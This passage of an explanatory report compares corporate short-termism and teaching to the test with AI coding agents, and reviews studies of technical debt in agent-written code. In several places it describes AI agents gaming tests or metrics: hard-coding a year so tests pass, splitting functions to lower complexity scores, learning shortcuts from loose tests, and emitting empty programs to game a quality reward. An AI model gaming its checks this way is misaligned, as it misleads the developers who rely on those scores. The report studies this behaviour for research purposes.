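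Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. American accounting rules explain this fairly well. A company must subtract research spending from profit at once but spreads the cost of a machine over several years, so cutting research raises this year's profit more. Stein describes a case consistent with this, in which the chip maker Analog Devices invested in young technology firms whose losses did not at first appear in its own income statement. In 1985 a new accounting standard required the company to include those losses. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while research inside the company kept growing. Analog Devices could have had other reasons for the cut, but the new standard made the investments look worse even if their economic value had not changed.

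Managers have personal reasons to meet earnings forecasts. In Terry's data, top executives whose companies just met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those whose companies just missed it. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave the following year, compared with an average departure rate of 12.3%.

The dates on which executives may sell their shares provide a cleaner test. Companies often pay executives in shares that *vest*, or become theirs to sell, several years later. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2012) compared quarters in which different amounts of this equity were due to vest. Companies had set the schedule years earlier, so the amount vesting in a quarter is unlikely to reflect investment opportunities at the time. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending, measured relative to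 total assets, was lower by 0.2% a year, which equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies also gave more positive earnings guidance in those quarters.

The later effects on such companies are the hardest part to establish. *Making Sense of Cents* (Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues, 2009) compares two groups of companies. The first narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, but with low-quality earnings, after cutting discretionary spending or adjusting accruals. The second narrowly missed the forecasts with high-quality earnings. The first group's shares did better in the short term but worse over three years. Insiders also sold more shares in the following year at companies that had cut spending to beat the forecast, which suggests that the managers knew what they had done. In Stein's model, deferral works without deceiving investors, who price the shares correctly from the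 start, so no such reversal would occur. The reversal suggests that in practice deferral may well deceive some investors.

### Doubts about the size of the harm

None of this proves that companies as a whole invest too little. The economist Michael Jensen argued in the 1980s that managers tend to waste money on projects they like, and that pressure from the stock market restrains them. The same facts often fit both views. Steven Kaplan found in 1988 that companies cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer takes over a company mostly with borrowed money. On Jensen's view, these companies were cutting waste. Stein replied that companies probably cut some good projects too, especially those recorded as running costs.

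Frequent share trading need not shorten a company's horizon. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can profit from a factory's modernization long before it pays off, because the share price rises as soon as other investors recognize its value. A share price is like a reward model that predicts later effects, and it has the same weakness, because it reflects only what investors can see or infer.

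Doubters also point out that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. Stein answers that this would happen even if managers were turning down good projects. If a manager accepts only projects with exceptional returns, every announcement is excellent news, and investors never hear about the ordinary profitable projects the manager rejected.

In Terry's model, managers gain personally from research because it enlarges what they control, so they would do more of it than the owners want. Boards respond by punishing missed profit targets, which raises the value of the average company by about 1%. But research also benefits other companies and their customers, and the company isn't paid for those benefits. When Terry includes them, short-termism lowers economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and social welfare by about 1%. Pressure that helps shareholders can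 therefore harm everyone else later. The gain to shareholders depends on the assumption that managers overvalue research, and it could become a loss if they don't.

Sceptics such as the economist Steven Kaplan and the legal scholar Mark Roe ask why decades of supposed short-termism have not had a clearer effect on profits and research spending. Terry's figures imply an effect that would be hard to detect. An economy that could have grown by 2% a year would grow by 1.95%, leaving output about 0.25% lower after five years, and other economic changes could easily hide that difference. The lack of a clearer effect is therefore consistent with Terry's estimate, but the sceptics are right about much of this, because the total damage looks modest even though managers regularly give up later value to meet targets.

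### Deferred pay and clawbacks

The obvious remedy is to make managers wait for their money. With *deferred pay*, a company grants shares or a bonus now but releases them later. With a *clawback*, the company recovers pay that a manager has received, usually because the results it was based on turned out to be wrong.

In the two-year example, forbidding the owner to sell any shares before the end would remove the problem, since the owner would bear the whole later cost. A partial restriction would still remove most of the waste. If the owner could sell only a tenth of the shares instead of a fifth, the amount moved forward would fall from $4 million to about $1.8 million, and the waste from $0.8 million to about $0.16 million. The waste falls faster than the amount moved because each extra dollar moved forward wastes more than the one before.

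Edmans and colleagues provide the best evidence that the timing of pay matters in practice. According to E-reward's *Executive reward and corporate investment*, they argue that reformers should worry less about how much chief executives earn, which averages about 0.05% of an American company's value, and more about how long they must wait for it. They did not test that reform directly, because they compared quarters under existing contracts rather than following companies that lengthened the wait. They also found that investment growth slows in the quarters when deferred shares vest, which shows a weakness of deferral. A vesting date ends another evaluation window, so moving it from year one to year four only delays the temptation to hold back investment. Releasing some shares each year would make the temptation smaller but more frequent.

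Stein reports a result by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole for the case where investors cannot see how much a company invests. Investors then cannot tell a manager who invests heavily from a lazy one, since both report low profits. To have a reason both to work hard and to invest, the manager must keep a stake for several periods, until the investment shows up in earnings. A takeover could force the manager to sell early, so Laffont and Tirole conclude that some barriers to takeovers may be worth having, even though they block some useful mergers. On Jensen's view, the same barriers would shelter bad managers.

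How well a clawback works should depend on what triggers it. If the company can recover pay only after correcting its published accounts, the clawback covers a manager who understated bad debts but not one who cancelled research, because the second manager's accounts were correct. Such a rule might push managers from the first method to the second, which the executives in the survey by Graham and colleagues already preferred. A clawback triggered by the later harm itself would avoid this problem, but someone would have to show that the company lacked a product in 2030 solely because of a budget cut in 2026.

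### Professors at the Air Force Academy

In companies it is difficult to know what would have happened without the pressure. This is much easier at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Scott Carrell and James West's *Does Professor Quality Matter* (2010) uses data from the academy to compare how professors affect students' results in their own course with how they affect the same students' results in later courses. The data cover 10,534 students who attended between autumn 2000 and spring 2007, according to Big Education Ape's *Two Professors Try to Redefine Professor Quality* (2010).

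At most universities, good students can seek out certain professors, professors set their own exams, and students who struggled can avoid the subject afterwards. The academy removes all three problems. It assigns students to professors at random, so each professor gets a similar mix. Everyone teaching a course uses the same syllabus and gives the same exam in a common testing period. Follow-on courses are compulsory, and the academy also assigns students to those at random. Kitchen table math's *student evaluations & college calculus at the USAFA* (2010) quotes a footnote in which Carrell and West give the example of a student who has a particularly bad instructor in the first calculus course and must still take the second one and six engineering courses, even if that student decides to major in the humanities.

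Students whose professors got good results in the first mathematics course did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. In mathematics and science, more senior, more experienced and more highly qualified professors tended to get lower results in the current course and higher ones later. In all subjects, students' ratings of their professors predicted results in the current course but predicted later results poorly. A university that promoted mathematics teachers on either exam results or ratings would therefore be using a score that poorly predicts, or is even negatively related to, what students retain.

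The correlation is negative across professors but very likely positive across students, as with viewing and retention on the streaming service. Students' grades alone would therefore be a misleading guide to choosing professors.

Orzel points out in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated* that the correlation across professors is also small. In the earlier model of selection on early value, a small negative correlation did no overall harm when the early gain was valuable in itself. But an exam mark is worth little to a future engineer unless the knowledge lasts, so nearly all the value comes late, and an academy that selects professors on marks does slightly worse than one that chooses at random. If the correlation were −0.1 (an invented figure), the professor with the best exam results out of 16 would on average be about 0.18 standard deviations below the mean in effect on later courses,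 which is a small loss.

Carrell and West suggest a mechanism in the conclusion that kitchen table math quotes. All professors have a copy of the exam before students take it, and they must decide how much time to spend on things that raise this term's marks but may add little lasting knowledge. This is the same competition for limited effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The explanation fits the results well, though the results don't show what the professors were thinking. One professor may drill likely questions knowing that the knowledge won't last, while another may do the same because they believe drill is good teaching. In both cases, the students would get good marks this term and poor ones later. The evidence also comes from a single military academy, and later grades are exam results too, not a measure of how well somebody eventually does the job.

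### What carries over to AI

The professors are a better comparison than the managers for an AI system that defers costs without foreseeing them. If the academy kept only the teachers with the best first-term results, later results would tend to suffer even if every teacher were sincere. The owner in Stein's model, by contrast, predicts both the later loss and how investors will read the report. Evidence that managers act on such predictions is not evidence that a coding agent does.

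A version of Stein's result still applies to training, for a simpler reason. Suppose developers know that test scores overstate the quality of an agent's repairs by ten points on average. They can subtract ten from every score to get an accurate average. But training depends on which attempts score higher than others, and the subtraction doesn't change their order, so training still favors the typed-in year as much as before. To change that, the developers need to know which repairs have the problem.

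Terry's comparison of near misses could also be useful for AI systems. Many coding tasks have a pass mark, such as a limit on running time. If an agent's programs finish just inside the limit far more often than just outside it, and those just inside are harder to maintain, the agent has probably been sacrificing something the score doesn't measure. The amount of bunching would be a poor measure of the harm. In Terry's model, bunching just above a target also reflects how much control managers have over the final figure, so a more skilful agent could produce more bunching without doing more damage.

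The remedies for people carry over less well to AI agents. Deferred pay works on people who want the money and expect to be there when it arrives. A manager who cuts research may also be fired, discredited or successfully sued over it years later. The agent that typed 2026 into the billing program may be out of service by the following January, and it may not want anything that a company could withhold. Developers can delay the score or retrain the agent on failures that appear late, but these measures change the policy through training and don't require it to expect anything. The people who build and deploy the agent can still be sued or have their careers damaged. Whether this helps depends on their bonuses and their customers' contracts running long enough for the failures to show.

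People also vary more than copies of a model do. One finance director may cut research spending to meet a forecast while another refuses, and investors and economists can eventually learn from comparing their companies. Thousands of copies of one coding agent have the same habits, so if they all hard-code the year, nobody can compare them with a more careful group.

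## Coding agents that build on their own earlier work: controlled tests

Researchers can create a comparison group even though all copies of a coding agent share its habits. They take a change that human developers once made, have an agent make the same change, and then have an agent do the next task on each version of the code. If the agent does worse on the agent-written version, that version has made later work harder.

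Ordinary coding benchmarks can't reveal such a problem. In the standard setup, which goes back to SWE-bench, the benchmark discards the agent's code after running hidden tests on it, and the next task starts again from the developers' code. An agent therefore never has to return to a program in which it hard-coded the year.

*Technical debt* is future work created by a software change that meets an immediate need. The principal is the work of fixing the cause, and the interest is the extra work that people or agents do until it is fixed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a small example in the instruction files that many projects keep for coding agents. A developer who changes a command or moves a folder may forget to update the file. Correcting it takes a one-line edit, but until someone makes that edit, each agent that follows the outdated line does extra work. Agents followed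 an outdated line to the wrong place in 133 runs. In 130 of those runs, they found the right place, mostly by searching the project, and finished the task without correcting the file. A benchmark that counts only passes and failures would show almost no harm from the outdated lines.

### Programs that grow by extension

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a coding agent's earlier decisions affect its later work. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch, and at each later one it must extend its own code to meet new requirements. Every checkpoint starts a new session, so only the code carries over. The agent sees a description of what the program should do but never the tests.

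In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version passes that version's tests as easily as an agent that keeps the language-specific parts separate, but has to rewrite much more code later.

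None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This standard is strict because the tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint. If only the tests for the newest requirements count, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself in two ways. The first, *structural erosion*, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and every loop. Each function gets a mass,

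mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, so a mass of 200, and ten small functions with a mass of 20 each. Its erosion is 50%. If the agent squeezes the next feature into the large function and takes it to complexity 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%.

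The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. It now read seven options with its own code, using a nearly identical pair of branches for each.

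For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects written by people, from hobby programs to major frameworks. Average erosion was 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44 respectively. The human figures hardly vary with a project's popularity. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. But nobody had human programmers attempt the same 36 problems, and a young program that gains a major feature at every step may well become tangled faster than an established one. Rates of change are even harder to compare, because each step for the agents is a whole set of new requirements, while each step for the human projects is the interval between two sampled revisions.

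Asking for better code helped, up to a point. One prompt listed habits to avoid, such as very large functions and needless checks. The published summaries disagree about the size of its effect: the abstract gives a reduction of up to a third in the starting levels, while the overview of the results gives up to 62% for erosion. The detailed results, averaged over all checkpoints, compare the plain prompt with this one:

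| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

Erosion fell by between a third and somewhat more than half, and verbosity fell by about 30%. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that the prompt improved the code agents started with but did not slow its decline, although with GPT 5.4 the code got better from start to finish.

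### Whether tangled code costs anything later

Erosion can be measured as soon as the agent writes the code, so it matters here only if it predicts later problems. In SlopCodeBench, it barely does. A program's erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.17 with the money the agent spent on that checkpoint. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Agents did pass fewer tests and spend more as the problems went on, but later checkpoints may simply be harder.

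An experiment with newer models supports the same conclusion. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After every edit, some agents received a list of the functions they had just changed that had a complexity above 6, and were asked to simplify them. Others received the same general instructions without any measurements.

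With the general instructions alone, final erosion was 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.53 for GLM and 0.43 for DeepSeek, so the problem persists in newer models. For Haiku, however, the general instructions were enough to reduce erosion from about 0.43 to 0.05. With measured reports after each edit, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 for every model at every checkpoint, so repeated reminders evidently work better than a single prompt at the start.

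If tangled code made later work fail, the agents with tidy code should have passed more tests at the last checkpoint. They didn't. When the agents also received reports on code their own tests had missed, the pooled difference was −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1, and some ways of handling unfinished runs turned this into a clear small loss. Chapados and colleagues still expect simpler code to pay off in larger programs and over longer histories. They also describe pass rates on SlopCodeBench as close to saturation, which leaves little room for improvement. (They count the share of tests that the final program passes. A program can pass nearly all of its tests and still fail the strict standard, which is how this fits with 14.8%.)

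The tidiness was also partly superficial. An agent can lower its erosion by splitting a long function into pieces that are each used only once. When Chapados and colleagues merged such pieces back together, only 8–18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. Total branching in those models' programs did fall by 14–21%, so the agents had simplified their code, but much less than the erosion figures suggest. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether simpler code helps than it first appears.

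### The same task from two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how an agent's earlier changes affect its later work. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 real Python projects. Each episode is a series of three changes that the project's developers made, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own. The task, the agent and the hidden tests are the same both times, so a difference in results should come from the starting code.

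The researchers ran five coding systems, each with two models, and collected 1,996 pairs of attempts. In all ten combinations, agents completed the new task less often when building on their own earlier work, by 5.6 percentage points on average (interval 4.1 to 7.2). Both attempts at the first change in each episode start from identical code, so the difference there is a check on chance. The attempts in the own-work condition succeeded 1.8 points more often at the first change, but 4.0 points less often at the second and 7.2 points less often at the third.

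If success also requires all earlier tests to pass, the loss grows to 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs by the state of the agent's own code at the start of the new task:

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Full success from developers' code | Full success from agent's code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
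| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Part of the loss in the second row is automatic, since an agent that inherits a failing test and leaves it failing can't achieve full success. But the agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 points less often in these cases. In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads text from a string. Its version dropped the line endings and failed the tests. On the next task, it found this code, copied the approach into another function and failed again.

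The disadvantage disappears in the last row, where the interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1. Agents did about as well or better on their own passing code as on the developers' code.

This result challenges the idea that passing code hides technical debt. If agents had written code that passed the tests but was hard to build on, the disadvantage should have persisted where every test passed. Instead, it was concentrated where tests were already failing before the new task began. Most of the damage that Pan and colleagues found therefore came from unrepaired failures that running the tests would have revealed immediately, rather than from problems that only appeared later.

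The result is less conclusive than the half-point limit suggests, because that limit applies to full success, which includes the earlier tests. For the new task alone, the estimate in the last row is −1.1 points and the interval reaches down to −3.8, so a modest loss is possible. The hidden tests also check only some of what a program should do.

The paper's own example, from a scheduling library, shows that code that passes its tests can cause trouble later. The first task was to make the library work under Python 3, which lacks the function xrange. The developers defined the missing name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the code that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. Later revisions from the project's history added code that used the name, and at the third task 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because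 the name did not exist. The delayed harm is real, but the example exaggerates it because the developers had written the new code for their own version of the file. A team working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name the first time they ran the new code.

Three changes are also too few to show how debt accumulates. A typical change in SWE-Maintain alters 17 lines, and a typical project has about 1,700. By the third task, the agent has made only two earlier changes to the code. If each made the next task one point harder, the loss would be well within the margin of error, but it would be serious if it added up over fifty changes. The episodes also wouldn't reveal a fault like the typed-in year, which takes time to appear, not just more changes. Histories long enough to show either problem exist mainly in live projects, such as those that adopted the AI code editor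 Cursor, where no experimenter decides who writes which change.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences and larger tasks. Its 98 tasks come from seven projects, and the developers' solutions average 570 lines. When each task started from the developers' code, leading models scored over 80% on a measure that combines new features completed with old ones left intact. When agents had to keep building on their own work, the best score was 38%. They kept completing new features at a nearly steady rate, but broken tests accumulated and later work suffered. This agrees with Pan and colleagues about where the trouble starts and suggests that the loss grows with the length of the history. Deng and colleagues did not separately analyze code that passed every earlier test, so their results don't show whether such code becomes a burden over a longer period.

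### Passing code that was harder to build on

Another paired experiment did find a drawback in agent-written code that had passed its tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four existing benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions that each task would require changing. An agent then rewrote those functions. The researchers kept its version only if it passed all the tests that the original code had passed and did not already solve the later task by accident. The same agent then attempted that task twice, once on its own version and once on the human original.

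The 16 comparisons cover four models on four benchmarks. Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human code in 12 of them, equally well in one and better in three. The largest loss was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of professional projects. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64% of those it was the attempt built on human code. Such an imbalance would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the cases were independent, but they are not entirely independent because the four models worked on many of the same tasks.

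Where the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.8 times as high. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty value. A language model that examined the later failures traced about a fifth of them to a change of this kind. The usual measures of code quality, the complexity and length of the first version, did not help predict which attempt would fail.

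Differences in the tests probably explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments. If an agent writes a function that silently accepts a missing value, the function behaves differently from the original from the start. If the existing tests never try a missing value, the function passes, and the difference matters only when a later task depends on it. Pan and colleagues used hidden tests that specifically covered the earlier changes, which would catch more such differences. If this explanation is right, thorough tests would have immediately caught some of the problems that appeared late in Patel and colleagues' experiment.

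The human version also has an advantage that has little to do with quality, because it is the code that people were looking at when they described the later problem, fixed it and wrote the tests for the fix. An agent working on a different version has to work out how the description applies to that code. Some models may also have seen the human code in training. Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage for passing code, even though their comparison shares some of these biases, but their changes were smaller, and they used newer models than GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, two of the four models that Patel and colleagues tested.

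The two experiments suggest that code that passes good tests is usually a sound basis for the next few changes, and that weaker tests miss differences that can lower later scores by several points. Neither experiment supports the stronger claim that agents write code that looks fine but soon becomes unworkable.

### What the tests miss on the day

A study METR published in March 2026 found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three well-known Python projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them, so they were stricter or more variable than the original reviewers. METR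 adjusted for this when estimating the rejection rate. On average, the models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not really solve the problem, broke something else, or were poorly written, for instance because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These problems were all visible at the time, so the study measures what a set of tests misses, not what happens later. Maintainers object to poor code partly because they expect it to create work later, but nobody merged the rejected changes to check whether it would.

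METR also warned against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Training on tests, or lack of skill?

When agents write code that causes problems later, the cause may be training on tests, or the agents may not yet be good enough to avoid those problems. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the same model write the same changes before and after such training. A third agent would then attempt the next task on each change that passed. If training selects for code that causes problems later, the trained model should pass more often, but its passing code should be harder to build on. No published study appears to have made this comparison, so the available evidence is indirect.

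The largest harm in SWE-Maintain seems better explained by a lack of skill. It came from changes that failed hidden tests. Training with such tests would give those changes no reward, so it should make them rarer. In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 passed the most checkpoints and also had the lowest erosion and verbosity, which suggests that skill improves both correctness and code quality. But this correlation is across models, and it could hide an opposite correlation among the actions available to a single model, much as students' grades misrepresented the effect of their professors.

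Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the tangled programs. When Chapados and colleagues pointed out complicated functions, agents on SlopCodeBench reworked 87–94% of them, and nearly all of the reworked functions ended up within the limit. The agents could write shorter, flatter functions but did not do so unprompted. Training on tests could have produced this habit, because it does not reward the extra effort. The instructions could have too, because the plain prompt in SlopCodeBench asks for a program that fully solves the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do," which gives an agent that takes it literally no reason to tidy up.

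Agents also seem to trade one quality against another, as the model of limited effort predicts. The prompt against bad habits lowered the share of checkpoints passed in full by 2.4 points on average. Chapados and colleagues found that erosion on SlopCodeBench rose by 0.057 when they reported only the lines that an agent's own tests had missed. Both effects come from instructions given during the work, so they show that the trade-off exists but not that training has led models to sacrifice one quality for another.

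Comparisons between released models don't show a clear effect of training either. In SWE-Milestone, OpenAI's GPT 5.2-Codex, a version of GPT 5.2 specialized for coding, scored 13.5%, while GPT 5.2 scored 23.3%. Deng and colleagues suggest that getting better at isolated coding tasks may not carry over to longer work. But if training had favoured quick results at the expense of later ones, the specialized model should have completed more new features and broken more old ones. It completed fewer new features, and its successor, GPT 5.3-Codex, outscored both models. METR found that models' pass rates on tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the rates at which maintainers accepted their code, as one would expect if developers were training on tests and neglecting whatever else maintainers look for. But the margin of error is wide, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error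 of 12.1, when counting only models that led the field at their release.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports the most relevant experiment. It tightened the tests for 4,889 training tasks where the original tests accepted shortcuts, then compared two training runs on identical tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stricter ones. The run with stricter tests was ahead at every point of comparison. It scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other had reached no more than 55.5 by step 350. Since nothing else differed, the gaps in the original tests must have affected what the model learned. It may have learned the shortcuts, or it may just have received less accurate feedback about what correct code looks like. The experiment shows that loose tests do harm in training, but it doesn't show that they cause problems in later work, because the score measures success on tasks without a later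 task built on the result.

Developers might try to prevent such habits by adding code quality to the reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports that when the developers of one method, REAL, rewarded quality alone, the model produced empty programs or bare comments, in which an automatic checker finds nothing wrong. Also requiring the code to pass tests rules out empty programs, but agents could still game the reward in subtler ways. A reward for low erosion would probably teach them to split long functions into single-use pieces, because such splitting accounted for most of the improvement when Chapados and colleagues merely asked for simpler code.

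## AI-written code in live software projects

The records of live projects show what developers later had to fix, undo or work around. But teams that choose to use AI may differ from teams that don't, so how well a study can isolate the effect of AI depends largely on what researchers compare the AI-assisted work with. One of the largest studies has no comparison.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

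Cursor's built-in agent can change many files at once, and a team can store standing instructions for the agent in a configuration file next to the project's code. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) searched public projects on the hosting site GitHub for these files and used the date a file first appeared as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least 10 stars (user bookmarks), most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

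The researchers compared the projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 that did not adopt it during the study. They used a statistical model to estimate, for each month, how likely a project was to adopt Cursor, given its age and recent activity. They then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language.

The matched projects were similar but not identical, so the study compares changes instead of levels. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the number of warnings about the code rises by 50% in projects that adopt Cursor and by 15% in similar projects that don't (invented figures). The method attributes the remainder to Cursor:

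1.50 / 1.15 − 1 = 30%.

The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without Cursor the adopters' warnings would also have risen by 15%. Nobody can observe this directly, but the assumption would be doubtful if the two groups were already drifting apart before adoption. He and colleagues found no significant drift in the months before adoption. That check can't detect teams that adopted Cursor because they were about to start a large piece of work and would have written a lot of code that month anyway.

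In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as the comparison predicted. After two months the gain had disappeared. Code quality got worse and stayed worse on two measures, the number of warnings from *static analysis* (in which a program inspects code without running it) and cognitive complexity (a score for how hard code is to follow).

He and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a different estimator. Their main method pools all the projects that have not yet adopted Cursor to predict what each adopter would have done without it. The alternative makes a separate estimate for each month's group of adopters and then averages the results. The table gives average effects after adoption, with 95% intervals worked out from the published standard errors:

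| Outcome | Pooled method | Group-by-group method |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% (+4 to +58) | +54% (+14 to +108) |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3% (−6 to +12) | −1% (−13 to +14) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% (+18 to +44) | −10% (−30 to +14) |
| Code complexity | +42% (+27 to +57) | −4% (−23 to +20) |
| Duplicated lines | +7% (−2 to +17) | 0% (−15 to +16) |

Adopters wrote more code under both methods, but quality suffered only under the pooled method. He and colleagues point out that many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects, which makes the alternative less able to detect a real effect. Small groups can't be the whole explanation, because the alternative's intervals exclude increases as large as 30% and 42%. Another difference is that the pooled method adjusts for changes in a project after adoption, such as its size and number of contributors, while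 the alternative adjusts only for the project's characteristics beforehand. He and colleagues prefer the pooled results but rightly advise caution about those on quality, including the often-quoted 30% and 42%.

There is some evidence that Cursor itself caused the decline. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits. The effects were weaker but still present when He and colleagues limited the analysis to very active projects.

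Much of the decline may come from having more code. In a separate analysis that adjusted for how fast each project was growing, Cursor had no measurable effect on warnings and raised complexity by only about 9%. He and colleagues conclude that a team working equally fast without Cursor might have had nearly as many warnings. But the pooled method also adjusts for lines of code, so the two analyses don't fully agree.

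The configuration files are an imperfect sign of adoption because they show that somebody set up Cursor but not how much the team used it, and some teams use Cursor without one. Developers in the comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with work done without AI. All the projects were open source, and half of them had three contributors or fewer. A company that requires a colleague to review every change might catch more problems. The data end in August 2025, and agents have changed a great deal since then.

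### How much the debt slows later work

Extra warnings are harmful mainly if they make later work slower. He and colleagues estimated this too, using all the projects in their sample, with and without Cursor. They related the lines added in one month to the complexity of the code in the month before. A busy month could itself make code more complex, so they predicted each month's complexity from its values two and three months earlier. The result was roughly

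lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.72).

If complexity doubles, the team adds 39% fewer lines of code the next month, since the exponent is −0.72 and 2^(−0.72) is about 0.61. If warnings double, the exponent is −0.59 and the fall is 33%. The paper gives falls of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these appear to be the increases that would follow from halving complexity or warnings.

By this estimate, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, and a 30% rise in warnings would reduce them by about 14%. These later reductions would be substantial, but far too small to explain why the early gain disappeared. In the same analysis, using Cursor multiplied the lines added by about 2.8, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain, which He and colleagues consider unlikely. They suggest that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and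 used it less. Teams that were still editing their Cursor files kept some of the extra speed, which fits this explanation. If speed fell simply because developers stopped using the tool, the code it wrote did not cause the slowdown.

The number of lines added is also a poor measure of progress. A team that spends a month simplifying its program may add very few lines and be better off for it.

### Issues that stay in the code

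The Cursor study compares whole projects, so it can't show which changes an agent wrote. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traces individual commits. Some AI tools leave a mark in a project's history, for example by listing themselves as a co-author. Liu and colleagues used such marks to collect about 302,600 commits by five assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit and counted an issue as introduced if it was new and was on a line the commit changed.

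They found 484,366 issues, from about 9% of the commits. *Code smells*, which make code harder to understand or change without necessarily breaking it, accounted for 89.3%. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security risks. The most common smell was an overly broad exception handler, which catches every kind of error, including unexpected ones. If the handler does nothing with the error, the program can carry on with missing data, and the fault may surface much later. Unused variables were the next most common, and they do little harm.

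The assistants' commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of about 7,000. But they introduced more errors than they fixed, and about 1.5 security risks for every one they fixed.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 105,364 (22.7%) remained in the latest version of the code. The study has no comparison with human-written commits, so this figure doesn't show whether AI-written code is harder to clean up. It would be harder if only 10% of the issues in human-written code lasted as long, and easier if 30% did. Liu and colleagues explain that a reliable human-only group is hard to assemble because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Earlier research that they cite found that code smells also tend to persist in human-written code.

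Among issues in AI-written code, 21.3% of those less than three months old remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers kept removing issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would be left. It seems that most issues disappear within weeks and developers tend to leave the rest alone. This is uncertain because the older issues come from earlier tools and partly different projects. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for an unrelated reason.

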